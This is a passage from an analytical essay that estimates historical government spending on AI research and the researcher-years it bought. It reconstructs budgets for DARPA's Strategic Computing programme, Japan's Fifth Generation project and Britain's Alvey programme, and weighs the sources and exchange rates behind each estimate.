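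At these shares, AI would account for about $200 million of the full $1 billion without the applications and up to about $450 million with them. Both figures depend on the 1986 and 1987 records being typical, but the second half of the programme looked different. By 1990 its research areas included applied mathematics and high-definition displays as well as vision and speech.

There seems to be no headcount to check any of this against. In late 1987 Strategic Computing had 153 projects at 91 institutions, averaging about $670,000 each for the year. A year later DARPA estimated that it had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and another 120 earn master's degrees. The degree counts cover all of computer science and leave out professors and company engineers. The engineers were a large group, since about 60% of the programme's money went to industry, according to the National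 Research Council.

### The federal AI tables

The council also reprints an annual series for all federal AI funding from 1984 to 1988, compiled by Goldstein (1992). It gives totals with and without Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research, without Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 31 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73 |
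| **Total without Strategic Computing** | **56.6** | **94.1** | **136** | **165** | **159** |
| Applied research, with Strategic Computing | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| **Total with Strategic Computing** | **105.6** | **157.1** | **252** | **257** | **274** |
| DARPA's part of the total with Strategic Computing | 77.6 | 112.1 | 179 | 179.5 | 187 |

The difference between the two totals is the amount Goldstein added for Strategic Computing. In 1986 it was $116 million, the programme's whole allocation. The AI total therefore includes the chips, the parallel computers, the networks and the computing centre at Syracuse. Only $19.8 million of the $116 million was for AI technology.

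Most of the other years also suggest that Goldstein added the budget of the entire programme. Goldstein added $49 million for 1984, when DARPA had planned to spend $50 million on the whole programme, and $63 million for 1985, which matches DARPA's later figure of $62.9 million. The $115 million for 1988 is the total in DARPA's annual report. The exception is 1987, for which Goldstein added $92 million, about $10 million less than the allocation Roland gives but still four times the AI technology budget.

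The next table replaces the figures for the whole programme with estimates for its AI part. The lower estimate counts only AI technology, and the higher one adds applications. For 1986 and 1987, the lower estimate is the recorded AI budget, and the higher one adds an assumed $27 million a year for applications. For the other years, AI technology is assumed to be 20% of the amount Goldstein added, or 45% with applications.

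| Federal AI funding (millions of dollars) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein's total with all of Strategic Computing | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| With AI technology only | 66 | 107 | 156 | 188 | 182 |
| With AI technology and applications | 79 | 122 | 183 | 215 | 211 |

The original total for 1986 is about 60% higher than the lower estimate and 40% higher than the upper one. Growth from 1984 to 1988 differs much less, at 2.6-fold with all of Strategic Computing included and 2.8-fold without it. But including the whole programme makes federal AI funding appear almost flat from 1986 to 1987, when funding outside the programme rose by 21%.

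The corrected series may still be too high. Roland puts the 1987 budget for AI and robotics in DARPA's main computing office, including its share of Strategic Computing, at $47 million. Goldstein's figures for DARPA that year total $110 million, even with only the AI technology part of Strategic Computing included. Some of the difference could be AI work in other DARPA offices, and Goldstein may have used a broader definition of AI. Roland's figure is also a budget projection, not a final account.

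A separate Defense Department series raises the same doubt. Air Force Magazine's *Funding for Critical Technologies* (1991) reproduces the department's figures for "Machine Intelligence & Robotics" across all its agencies, which total $551 million for 1987 to 1991, including $162 million in 1991. That leaves $389 million for 1987 to 1990, while Goldstein's defence total with Strategic Computing is about $450 million for the first two of those years alone. The department may have put some AI under other headings, such as software engineering or data fusion, so its figures don't prove that Goldstein's are wrong, but they make it hard to believe that all of Strategic Computing belongs in an AI total.

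Goldstein's division between basic and applied research also needs to be read with care. In 1985, following guidance from Congress, DARPA moved its Intelligent Systems project from its basic research account to one called Strategic Technology. Anyone tracking only the basic research account would see DARPA's main AI project disappear that year. But in Goldstein's series, DARPA's basic AI funding rises from $21.6 million to $34.1 million, so Goldstein probably classified the work by content rather than by account.

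### From 1989 to 2000

DARPA's support for AI fell sharply at the end of the 1980s. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the main computing office in 1987, thought AI lacked the fundamental ideas it needed and that more money would not produce them. He preferred to back parallel computing, which was advancing quickly. Roland reports that the office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz managed the basic and Strategic Computing money as a single budget, which makes the two harder to separate from then on. After he left in 1989, his successor, Barry Boehm, restored some of the AI funding.

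The records become thinner in the 1990s, partly because DARPA spread AI across programmes with other names. The National Research Council describes three of them. The information sciences budget, which paid for basic research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. It covered speech recognition and machine learning, but also microelectronics and software development. An applied programme called Intelligent Systems and Software received about $60 million in 1995, some of it for manufacturing automation. The council gives no budget for the third programme, which combined information from different military databases.

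In 1991 the Defense Department planned to request between $142 million and $146 million a year for machine intelligence and robotics from 1992 to 1997, according to Air Force Magazine. Congress did not always follow such plans. For 1991 the department had requested $116 million and received $162 million. The department planned to hold AI funding roughly level while high-performance computing grew from $108 million in 1991 to $350 million in 1997. Someone who treated high-performance computing as the continuation of Strategic Computing, and all of Strategic Computing as AI, would wrongly conclude that AI funding was about to triple.

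The estimates below extend the low and high ARPA series for 1963 to 1982 and are in current dollars. For 1984 to 1988, the low estimate combines Goldstein's figures for DARPA's basic AI research with the figures for Strategic Computing's AI technology, except that it uses Roland's $47 million for 1987. The high estimate combines Goldstein's figures for all DARPA AI outside Strategic Computing with those for the programme's AI technology and applications.

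| Period | Low estimate | High estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $17 million | $29 million | Interpolation; the 1984 figures |
| 1984–1988 | $245 million | $500 million | Goldstein's tables; Strategic Computing's AI budgets |
| 1989–1990 | $60 million | $155 million | The computing office's 1989 budget; Defense Department totals |
| 1991–1996 | $170 million | $530 million | The information sciences budget; one year of the applied programme |
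| 1997–2000 | $90 million | $330 million | None; 1996 levels carried forward |
| **Total** | **$580 million** | **$1.54 billion** | |

For 1989 and 1990, the high estimate assumes that DARPA received 80% of the Defense Department's money for machine intelligence and robotics, about the share in Goldstein's figures for 1987 and 1988. For 1991 to 1996, the low estimate counts all of the information sciences budget as AI and leaves out applied work, two errors that partly cancel. The high estimate adds $60 million a year for Intelligent Systems and Software, although that figure is on record only for 1995.

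The estimates for 1984 to 1988 are the best supported, and no direct evidence supports those for 1997 to 2000. The sources also change between 1988 and 1989. Average spending in the high series falls from $100 million a year to less than $80 million, partly because the Defense Department's narrower count replaces Goldstein's broad one. The cut in Roland's figures, from $47 million to less than $31 million, is better evidence of a decline because both numbers cover AI and robotics in the same office.

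## Checking a budget against a headcount: Japan's Fifth Generation project

There is no headcount for Strategic Computing, but several people who studied Japan's Fifth Generation project recorded how many researchers worked at its central laboratory in Tokyo. An analyst can therefore estimate the project's researcher-years from its staff as well as from its budget. The two estimates differ widely. The budget comes to more than ¥50 million per researcher-year at the laboratory, roughly ten times an engineer's pay. Much of the difference seems to be money that went to uncounted people at computer firms.

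### A laboratory of borrowed researchers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent 1979 to 1981 planning a computer that would reason from stored knowledge. It would have about a thousand processors working in parallel, whereas ordinary computers carried out one instruction at a time. Programmers would use a logic language such as Prolog, in which they state facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to develop the machine and its software.

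Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp lent ICOT its researchers, all engineers under 35 (Ray, 1993, *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*). MITI had planned for the firms to match its money, but they sent only people, at the government's expense. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, attributes their reluctance to the research being risky and having no obvious products. The shared laboratory also made it hard for any firm to divert the money to its own projects. ICOT did, however, give the firms contracts to do research and build the machines.

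This arrangement avoids two common problems in counting researcher-years. The researchers were assigned full-time, so a year at ICOT is a full researcher-year, with no teaching to subtract. MITI also paid for them, so the project's budget includes their cost. If their employers had kept paying them, the budget would have included almost no salaries. There may be small exceptions, since the National Academies list national laboratories among the organisations that lent researchers, and those laboratories may have kept paying the staff they lent.

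### The budget, year by year

JIPDEC, the non-profit centre that had run MITI's planning study, published the yearly budgets in its *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993). Japanese fiscal years begin in April.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Yen (billions) | Dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Initial | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 1983 | Initial | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| 1984 | Initial | 5.1 | 23.7 |
| 1985 | Intermediate | 4.7 | 21.9 |
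| 1986 | Intermediate | 5.55 | 34.5 |
| 1987 | Intermediate | 5.6 | 35.0 |
| 1988 | Intermediate | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| 1989 | Final | 6.5 | 40.6 |
| 1990 | Final | 7.0 | 43.7 |
| 1991 | Final | 7.2 | 51.4 |
| 1992 | Final | 3.6 | 25.7 |
| **Total** | | **54.05** | **327** |

The printed total is ¥54.6 billion, about 1% more than the sum of the yearly figures, which is too small a difference to matter. The number of years covered matters more. Ray writes that the project had spent some ¥54 billion by the end of its original ten years, but the table shows only about ¥50.5 billion for those years. The rest paid for an eleventh year, which MITI added to evaluate and improve the final system.

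The project's budget also started small. Spreading the total evenly over the project's years would give ¥4.9 billion for 1982, about twelve times the actual budget.

These figures are budgets, not audited spending, and the one for 1992 was still an estimate. But MITI had to negotiate each year's money with the Ministry of Finance, so the budgets should be much closer to what it spent than any figure from the launch. The figure reported abroad at the launch was $850 million. At 215 yen to the dollar, the rate in JIPDEC's table for the early years, that is ¥183 billion, more than three times the eventual budget.

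The firms' refusal to pay explains part of the gap. According to Cusumano, the government's roughly ¥50 billion was half of MITI's original proposal, which had counted on contributions from industry. MITI had therefore proposed about ¥100 billion, or $465 million at the same rate. Someone may then have doubled this total, even though it already included the firms' half. This is only a guess, but ¥200 billion at 235 yen to the dollar is almost exactly $850 million.

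Inflated figures were still appearing in 1989, when Tech Monitor reported that MITI would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992. JIPDEC's table lists $161 million for those four years. Exchange rates cannot explain the difference, because the yen budgets would equal $240 million only at about 101 yen to the dollar, and the 1989 rate was closer to 140.

The table leaves out some work at either end. Before the first budget year, MITI's planners held well over a hundred meetings. If twenty people gave a day to each of a hundred meetings, that comes to about eight researcher-years, too few to matter. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) describes a two-year follow-on project, after the last budget year, to make the software run on ordinary computers. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) accordingly dates the project's completion to March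 1995. A yearly average is accurate only if the money and the dates cover the same period.

### Fifty-four million yen a year

According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), a University of Texas report, the project received ¥54.15 billion and employed around 100 young engineers. A hundred engineers working for ten years amount to 1,000 researcher-years, at about ¥54 million each.

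That calculation divides eleven years of money by ten years of work and treats ICOT as fully staffed from the start. Cusumano gives 50 researchers at the start and 90 in 1989. Ray gives 50 in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990. The National Academies give more than 100 around the start of the final stage, slightly above Cusumano's figure for the same time.

No complete yearly series seems to exist, but these figures are enough for an estimate. If ICOT had 50 researchers a year until 1985, grew steadily to 90 in 1989 and had 100 from 1990 to 1992, it provided 800 researcher-years, 700 of them in the first ten years. Ray reports that 184 researchers worked there in that time, so the average stay would be 3.8 years, which is believable for people on loan. A constant staff of 100 would mean an average of 5.4 years.

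Correcting the estimate from 1,000 researcher-years to 800 raises the budget per researcher-year to about ¥68 million. This is even harder to explain, since a young engineer might have earned ¥5 million a year.

Overheads can't explain much of this. ICOT had to pay for offices near central Tokyo, support staff and a series of international conferences. But even if these overheads tripled the cost of an engineer to ¥15 million, that would still be less than a quarter of the ¥68 million.

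The machines also cost money. ICOT had about 100 workstations built for its researchers, followed by several large parallel machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of the parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. These may have cost less than their processor counts suggest, because the hardware shrank quickly. Based on board counts from JIPDEC and Kahaner, an early workstation with full memory needed about 27 circuit boards, while one processor of a late parallel machine needed about two. A hundred workstations therefore contained at most 2,700 boards, and the roughly 1,000 processors of the final machines took up about 2,000.

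No prices are on record. If a workstation cost ¥20 million and a board cost the same in both kinds of machine, all this hardware came to about ¥3.5 billion, or 6% of the budget. Later workstations, custom chips and testing would add to that, though the planners dropped an early idea of developing new chip technology. With these included, ¥5 billion to ¥15 billion seems a generous estimate. Designing the machines probably cost more than the parts, and most design spending goes to staff.

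No source gives the number of remaining staff, the contractors' engineers. Ray says that contracts with the firms took a substantial part of the budget but gives no figure. Cusumano names Mitsubishi as the hardware builder. NEC also took part, since it had equipment at the project's 1992 exhibition. The equipment did not carry the company's logo because NEC wanted no public association with the project.

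Sigma, another MITI programme, was a five-year project to improve Japanese software tools. It began in 1985 with about ¥25 billion from government and industry. Cusumano reports about 50 engineers in its central office and at least 300 more at contractors, so counting only the central office would miss at least six of every seven engineers. If 350 engineers worked full time for five years, Sigma cost about ¥14 million per engineer-year. That is a reasonable cost for Japan in the 1980s, and it supports the ¥15 million figure above.

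The next table applies such prices to the Fifth Generation budget. Pay and overheads exclude the project's machines, which have their own row.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and overheads per person-year | ¥20 million | ¥15 million |
| Cost of ICOT's 800 researcher-years | ¥16 billion | ¥12 billion |
| Machines and parts | ¥15 billion | ¥5 billion |
| Left for staff at the firms | ¥23 billion | ¥37 billion |
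| Person-years at the firms | 1,150 | 2,470 |
| Researchers among them | Half | All |
| **Researcher-years, ICOT and firms** | **about 1,400** | **about 3,300** |

The headcount of 800 is too low by a factor of 1.7 to 4. Dividing the whole budget by the same two prices gives 2,700 and 3,600 researcher-years, which is too high by a factor of 1.1 to 2. For this project, the budget is at least as good a guide to total effort as the headcount, even though the headcount looks more reliable.

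The low estimate is probably nearer the truth, because Cusumano writes that the project called for most of the research to take place in common laboratories. ICOT's researchers outnumber the firms' in the low estimate, while the firms have three times as many as ICOT in the high one. The Fifth Generation project could not have matched Sigma's ratio of six contractors to every central engineer, because at ¥15 million each, the contractors and ICOT's staff would have cost ¥84 billion.

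### What the yen was worth

Most English-language accounts give the budget in dollars, which adds an error from the choice of exchange rate. One often repeated figure is ¥57 billion, or $320 million, which implies about 178 yen to the dollar. Ishikawa converts ¥54.15 billion to $416.54 million, which implies exactly 130. Ishikawa's total is 5% lower in yen but 30% higher in dollars.

The yen rose from about 250 to the dollar in 1982 to fewer than 130 in 1992. JIPDEC's table converts the budget at 215 yen to the dollar until 1985, 160 from 1986 to 1990 and 140 after that. Because of the first change in rate, the budget grew by 58% in dollars between 1985 and 1986, but by only 18% in yen. The dollar column therefore exaggerates the project's growth in a year when ICOT may have added about ten researchers.

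The choice of exchange rate also changes the estimated number of researchers if the analyst divides the dollar budget by an American cost per researcher. Suppose a researcher-year in the United States cost $150,000. The Texas budget would buy about 2,800 researcher-years at 130 yen to the dollar and 2,000 at 178, even though MITI spent the same yen and the same people did the work.

Purchasing power parity is a better rate for this. It is the rate at which a typical collection of goods and services costs the same in both countries, so it reflects what money bought in Japan and does not jump with currency trading. But engineers' pay can differ between countries by more or less than the prices of those goods and services. It is better still to use local wages and divide the project's yen budget by the yen cost of a researcher in Japan, which requires no exchange rate.

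### How much of it was AI

ICOT aimed to build an intelligent machine, but much of its work was computer engineering. No breakdown of the budget by subject seems to survive. JIPDEC's history names knowledge processing and parallel processing as the two main targets, with logic programming as the link between them. It then mentions, "besides this language oriented research", fundamental work on AI and software engineering, including theorem proving, knowledge representation and reasoning from incomplete information.

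ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* sorts the results into three groups. The first is the parallel machine, its operating system and KL1, the logic language it ran. The second is knowledge bases and automated reasoning, including a theorem prover. The third is applications, such as a legal reasoning system and programs for genetic data. If spending were split equally, AI would account for half of it by JIPDEC's two targets and two-thirds by ICOT's three groups. The machines probably cost more than an equal share, so a third is a sensible low estimate for AI.

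There is a case for counting everything, including the hardware, because ICOT designed its machines to run logic programs for AI. DARPA's parallel computers, by contrast, were soon used mainly for scientific calculation. Shapiro (1992), an outside evaluator, restated the project's goal as integrated hardware and software for "Knowledge Information Processing". If that goal counts as AI, the machine was arguably part of the experiment.

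The other outside evaluations of 1992 make that harder to accept. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, calls the project "an outstanding success" and singles out three technical achievements: logic as a common framework for designing machines and software, the gains from parallelism, and efficient software production in logic. All three are about how to build computers and programs rather than anything a machine had learned to understand or solve. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, stresses the training of a generation of computer scientists, and Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the original plan the most valuable part.

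The evaluators were not neutral. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* describes the overseas guests as scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Bibel had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference where the plans were announced, and Tick had worked alongside ICOT's researchers. Their praise is weak evidence that the project succeeded but better evidence of what the work was, because they knew it well and had no reason to play down the AI.

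ICOT also left out large parts of the field. It did little with Lisp, and Ray notes that neural networks, which learn from examples, were outside its research agenda. These omissions don't lower the AI share, since work on logic is AI whether or not other approaches later did better. But they make ICOT's budget a poor guide to Japanese AI as a whole. Cusumano reports that the companies pursued those other approaches in their own laboratories, and no MITI budget includes what they spent.

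| What counts as AI | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, knowledge bases and applications, at less than an equal share | One-third | ¥18 billion |
| Knowledge processing, at an equal share | Half | ¥27 billion |
| The whole project | All | ¥54 billion |

Counting half of the project as AI is most consistent with the earlier treatment of Strategic Computing, which left out the parallel computers. Applied to the totals above, that share gives about 700 to 1,650 researcher-years of AI. ICOT's own headcount gives 800, which is within that range only because two errors offset each other. It includes people who worked on operating systems and leaves out people at the firms who worked on AI. AI's true share of the researchers may also be higher than half, since some of the money for the parallel computers went to parts and manufacturing instead of researchers.

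### Before and after the Fifth Generation

MITI had paid for AI under another name in the 1970s. Its Pattern Information Processing System project ran from 1971 to 1980 with about ¥22 billion in funding, according to Cusumano. The main problem was recognising Japanese characters, which were slow to type and hard to process. The computer manufacturers developed separate parts, and a government laboratory put them together. Toshiba and Fujitsu later sold products based partly on this work, including high-resolution displays and machines that read addresses for the post office. Most definitions of AI include character recognition but not display hardware. The project also tended to merge with work the firms already had under way, so even a complete staff list would be hard to interpret.

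The Real World Computing programme followed the Fifth Generation project and aimed, over ten years, to make computers handle information as flexibly as people do. Ray gives its expected funding as "60 million yen", with about 90% from MITI. The figure must be a slip for ¥60 billion, because ¥60 million over ten years would hardly have paid for one engineer. Having learned from ICOT, MITI wanted to try several approaches before choosing among them.

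The programme's AI share is no easier to determine. Its executive director called the work very basic and said there was no intention of building even a prototype computer, yet a planning text reproduced by the United Nations University includes research on massively parallel hardware. Treleaven read the programme's documents and found them strikingly similar to the Fifth Generation plan.

The estimates below cover AI spending up to 2000. For Real World Computing, they assume nine years at ¥6 billion a year. The low estimates count half of each programme as AI, but only a third of the Fifth Generation.

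| Programme | Low estimate | High estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition, 1971–1980 | ¥11 billion | ¥22 billion | One total for ten years |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | ¥18 billion | ¥54 billion | Yearly budgets; no split by subject |
| Real World Computing, 1992–2000 | ¥27 billion | ¥54 billion | An expected total, corrected for a misprint |
| **Total** | **¥56 billion** | **¥130 billion** | |

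The Real World Computing row is the weakest, because it uses MITI's spending forecast from before the work had properly begun, and MITI's forecast for the Fifth Generation had been double the actual spending. The pattern-recognition project had a small budget in yen, but its staff was not necessarily small. Japanese wages roughly tripled during the 1970s, so a billion yen paid for far more engineers in 1971 than it did at ICOT.

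## Matching funds and work that would have happened anyway: Alvey

Britain set up the Alvey programme in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Japanese firms refused to match their government's money for that project, but British firms in Alvey agreed to pay half the cost of their own research. Alvey's headline figure of £350 million therefore includes about £150 million that firms were supposed to contribute, and there seems to be no record of what they actually paid. Some of the research they put forward was also work they had planned to do anyway.

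### British AI before 1983

In the 1960s the Science Research Council, a public body that funded university research, helped set up a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh with a grant that the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as sizable. The council's Engineering Board paid for AI as part of computer science, according to an overview attached to a copy of the survey by Lighthill (1973), *Lighthill 1973 Report*. A total for AI would therefore be hard to extract from the council's accounts.

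The council had commissioned that survey because it doubted that British AI was delivering the promised results. James Lighthill, a mathematician, was meant to be impartial because he came from outside the field, but *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Lighthill's papers also record his fee, one of the few exact sums from this period of British AI, as £491.40 for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

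Lighthill divided AI into automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and work such as robotics that was supposed to connect the two. He criticised the connecting work most harshly. A council that accepted this division could keep funding much of the same research under the name of engineering or neuroscience. A fall in spending on "AI" after 1973 would therefore be poor evidence that the researchers had stopped their work.

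Accounts differ on how much Lighthill's report damaged British AI research. Lighthill wrote in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after the changes his report prompted, but he was defending his own work. *Contemporary Cybernetics*, summarising an evaluation by the consultant Erik Arnold, reports that when Japan announced its plans, Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department that could do research and development in the field.

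Britain may have done a substantial amount of AI research before Alvey, even though it spent little money on it. If it had an average of 50 AI researchers from 1965 to 1982, they did 900 researcher-years of work. At an assumed £10,000 a year each, they cost £9 million in total, far less than Alvey would spend on AI in about five years. The figure of 50 is a guess, but it is easy to substitute another number, because counting people gives researcher-years directly, without converting to money and back.

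### Where the £350 million came from

John Alvey, head of research and development at British Telecom, chaired the committee that proposed the programme in 1982. According to Keliher's thesis *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987), which is based on interviews with about sixty people, the committee wanted the government to pay 90% of a £350 million package. The government reduced its share to 60% and then to 50%. It announced its response to the committee in April 1983, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

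The government settled on £200 million, according to Keliher. The Department of Industry promised £110 million, the Ministry of Defence £40 million, and the research council, by then called the Science and Engineering Research Council, £50 million for university research. The £200 million is 57% of £350 million, although firms were supposed to pay half. The universities account for the difference. If the research council paid their costs in full, firms had to match only the other £150 million, which brings the total to £350 million.

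The firms' share therefore depended on how much public money went to universities. In Keliher's figures to June 1987, the government provides £202 million and industry £131 million, which implies £71 million for universities rather than the planned £50 million. Each extra pound for universities reduced what firms had to contribute, so the programme's total cost fell without saving the government any money.

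Reports abroad usually gave the larger total. The Scientist's *Alvey provides model for collaboration* put the five-year budget at $630 million, almost half of it from industry. Treating the whole amount as government money would overstate public spending by three-quarters.

### Money committed and money paid

The government can't have paid all of the £202 million by June 1987, although Keliher labels it as expenditure. According to Hansard (1985), the industry department, by then the Department of Trade and Industry, paid £6.5 million in the financial year 1984–85 and expected to pay £18 million in 1985–86. A later answer in Hansard (1985) forecast £20.8 million for 1986–87 and £23 million for 1987–88. On these figures, the department had paid roughly £51 million by June 1987. Even if the other two funders had already paid their full £90 million, the total would have been about £141 million,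 so the rest must be commitments.

Brian Oakley, the director of Alvey, feared that the Treasury would take back any uncommitted money, and he pressed his staff to "spend, spend, spend", according to Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*. The head of the microchip programme committed about 65% of a five-year budget within six months. The Alvey directorate had no working system for tracking its spending until February 1986.

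Because of the delay, spreading Alvey's funding evenly over 1983 to 1988 would date much of the research too early. The department's actual and forecast payments up to March 1988 total £68 million, which left £42 million of its £110 million for later, although the programme was due to end that June. One large project started in February 1985 and was expected to take five years.

### What the firms put in

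Matching funds are the part of a project's cost that participating firms must pay themselves. The total for Alvey's matching funds is an assumption. In Keliher's table, industry's contribution equals the government's contribution minus the research council's, and Keliher notes that there is "no way of proving or disproving these estimates".

One project allows a partial check. Plessey, an electronics company, led an attempt to build a word processor that took dictation, at a planned cost of £7.5 million, but abandoned it in 1987. A press report quoted by Keliher put the grants at £700,000 and the company's own costs at £500,000. That fits equal matching if £200,000 of the grants went to the universities in the project. On these figures, the partners spent less than a fifth of the planned cost.

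Suppose a firm already employs ten researchers on expert systems, at a cost of £400,000 a year. It enters their work as an Alvey project and receives £200,000. The accounts now show a £400,000 project, half of it matching funds, but the same ten people are doing the same research. The firm has £200,000 to spare. If it uses that money to hire five more researchers for a different project, it does more research, but the extra work does not appear in Alvey's records.

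The firm could also overstate its costs. If the ten researchers cost £200,000 and the firm reports £400,000, the grant covers their full cost and the matching funds pay for nobody. Inflated costs make a count of researcher-years too high, but relabelling existing research does not, because that research was still done.

Several people in the industry told Keliher that the programme supported work they already had in mind. One, from a software company, said that Alvey let it do the research "we thought we wanted to do anyway". Another said that large firms had their biggest projects ready before the programme began. Robert Morland, who ran the microchip programme, told Ringrose that GEC, which received the most of any firm, used Alvey money to support its private projects.

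Matching seems to have been a burden for some firms. According to a survey for the directorate, small companies found a 50% grant unattractive, and Ringrose writes that small software houses could not afford their half. If these firms had already been paying for suitable research, they could have taken the grant at little extra cost. Their reluctance suggests that joining would have meant paying for new research. Large firms had far more existing research that they could enter into the programme.

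Firms could also relabel less existing work as Alvey research in AI than in microchips, because they were doing so little AI research. In November 1984 Oakley worried that the amount in industry was "just too small" for a decent programme. Ratings from 1986 also suggest less relabelling in AI, since research that is close to sale is more likely to have been under way already. Monitoring officers judged the prospects for commercial use good or excellent in only 26% of AI projects, compared with 43% of microchip projects and 39% of software engineering projects.

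There were exceptions. Systems Designers, a software company, worked with Sussex University on two projects to improve POPLOG, a programming tool. The university had developed POPLOG before Alvey, and the company was already selling it. The projects cost more than £280,000 in total. The improvements may have been worthwhile, but the company had an obvious reason to make them without a grant.

### Five totals for AI

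Alvey's name for AI was "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS), meaning programs that draw inferences from stored knowledge to perform a task. The projects included a vision system that built three-dimensional descriptions of moving scenes and software to monitor the condition of helicopter gearboxes. Keliher collected several figures for the cost of the IKBS programme.

| Figure | IKBS total | What it covers |
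|---|---|---|
| Alvey committee's plan, 1982 | £26 million | Public money and firms' contributions |
| Official figure, April 1986 | £33.9 million | Public money for projects and publicity |
| Programme director, 1986 conference | £43.3 million | The same, plus infrastructure and management |
| Official figure, 1987 conference | £34.7 million | Public money for projects and publicity |
| Confidential report, June 1987 | £32.9 million | Public money for projects and publicity |

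Most of the gap between the two 1986 figures is overheads. The higher figure includes £6.3 million for infrastructure and £2.5 million for management, which together add about a quarter to the cost of the projects and publicity. The infrastructure belongs in the total because it is part of the full cost of a researcher-year. Including the directorate's management costs is harder to justify, since an ordinary laboratory's costs would not include them.

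The official total of commitments fell by £1.8 million during 1987, almost entirely in a category called research systems. The reason is not recorded, but such a total can fall when projects stop early. In one project that did, Cambridge University and the firm High Level Hardware were adapting a computer to run AI programs. The planned cost was almost £130,000. The research assistant and another assistant left after nine months, and the project ended.

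The planned £26 million included the firms' share, but the later official totals cover only public money, so comparing them understates how far the programme grew. Keliher's figure for June 1987, which includes an assumed £18 million from firms, is £51 million, almost double the plan.

Three explanations for the growth are on record, and all of them could be true:

- One of Keliher's interviewees suggested that the directorate had moved money from the demonstrators, which were large projects meant to show the new technology in use.
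- Ringrose found that the directorate moved money from microchips when good IKBS proposals exceeded the funds available. Big hardware firms were slow to send in proposals, while the AI researchers met their deadlines.
- The directorate also charged a separate programme in computer architecture to the IKBS budget.

Money moved from microchips or demonstrators paid for additional AI research, so it should count. The same reasoning does not apply to the architecture programme, which took almost half of the 1987 official figure (£16.9 million of £34.7 million). Its largest project, Flagship, cost £16 million including the firms' share and brought together ICL, Plessey and two universities to build a parallel computer. An analyst who treats IKBS and AI as the same would count all of this work as AI.

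The official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy and colleagues, 1991), separately lists £20 million of public money for IKBS and £11.7 million for architecture, in a table that Ringrose reprints. Their sum, £31.7 million, is almost the same as the confidential figure for June 1987 excluding publicity, but the evaluation puts over £5 million less under architecture than Keliher's figures do. The total is therefore well supported, but its division between AI and computer design remains uncertain.

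### Speech, vision and the demonstrators

Alvey put speech and computer vision in another programme, on the "man-machine interface", which also paid for screens and for studies of how people use computers. The estimates for Strategic Computing counted speech and vision as AI, so those for Alvey should count them too. Alvey's organisation supports this, since its research clubs for speech and for vision were run jointly with IKBS, and some vision projects were already in the IKBS budget.

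According to official figures for 1987, speech received £4.5 million and image processing £9.4 million. Together they received 44% of the interface programme's £31.6 million. The other 56% went to screens and to research on users, little of which was AI. Ringrose writes that very little money went to speech and image processing, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The five demonstrators varied more. One was a system to help people find out which social security benefits they could claim, and another applied AI to the design and manufacture of small mechanical devices. Plessey's word processor was also an AI project. A fourth combined a portable cellular telephone and secure electronic mail with two expert systems, one for traffic reports and one for electrical faults. The fifth was about connecting computers made by different companies and had no evident AI in it.

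Counting half of the demonstrator money as AI seems fair for a high estimate. A low estimate should leave all of it out, just as the low estimate for Strategic Computing left out military applications. Much of the work was engineering. Within three years of the start of the £7.5 million mobile project, companies were advertising a "mobile office" that could exchange data, so at least one product reached the market too early to have needed much research.

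### Who did the research

Keliher lists 103 IKBS projects. Universities and polytechnics carried out 49 of them without an industrial partner, firms carried out 7 alone, and the two worked together on 47. Many of the academic projects had an "uncle", a firm that supervised the work but put no money into it, so these projects brought in no matching funds.

Universities had most of the projects, but firms received more of the money because industrial projects were larger. Firms received £11.8 million of the £20 million in the evaluation's table, and universities £7.8 million. ICL received about £4.9 million for 10 IKBS projects, including architecture, while Imperial College received £2.2 million for 18. If firms did match their grants, they were responsible for about three-quarters of all IKBS spending outside architecture.

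Three-quarters of the money probably paid for less than three-quarters of the researcher-years, because university researchers cost less. British research councils also generally paid for assistants and equipment while the universities paid the professors, so the professors' time on Alvey projects added researcher-years at no cost to Alvey.

Keliher's remark that the Alvey community had almost 2,000 participants is the closest thing to a headcount. If all of them worked full-time for five years, the £333 million in public and matching funds comes to about £33,000 per person per year, which is believable for an industrial researcher with equipment and overheads. The £202 million in public money alone comes to about £20,000, which looks rather low. This suggests that firms did contribute, but the evidence is weak because some participants were surely part-time or managers, and much of the money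 had yet to be spent.

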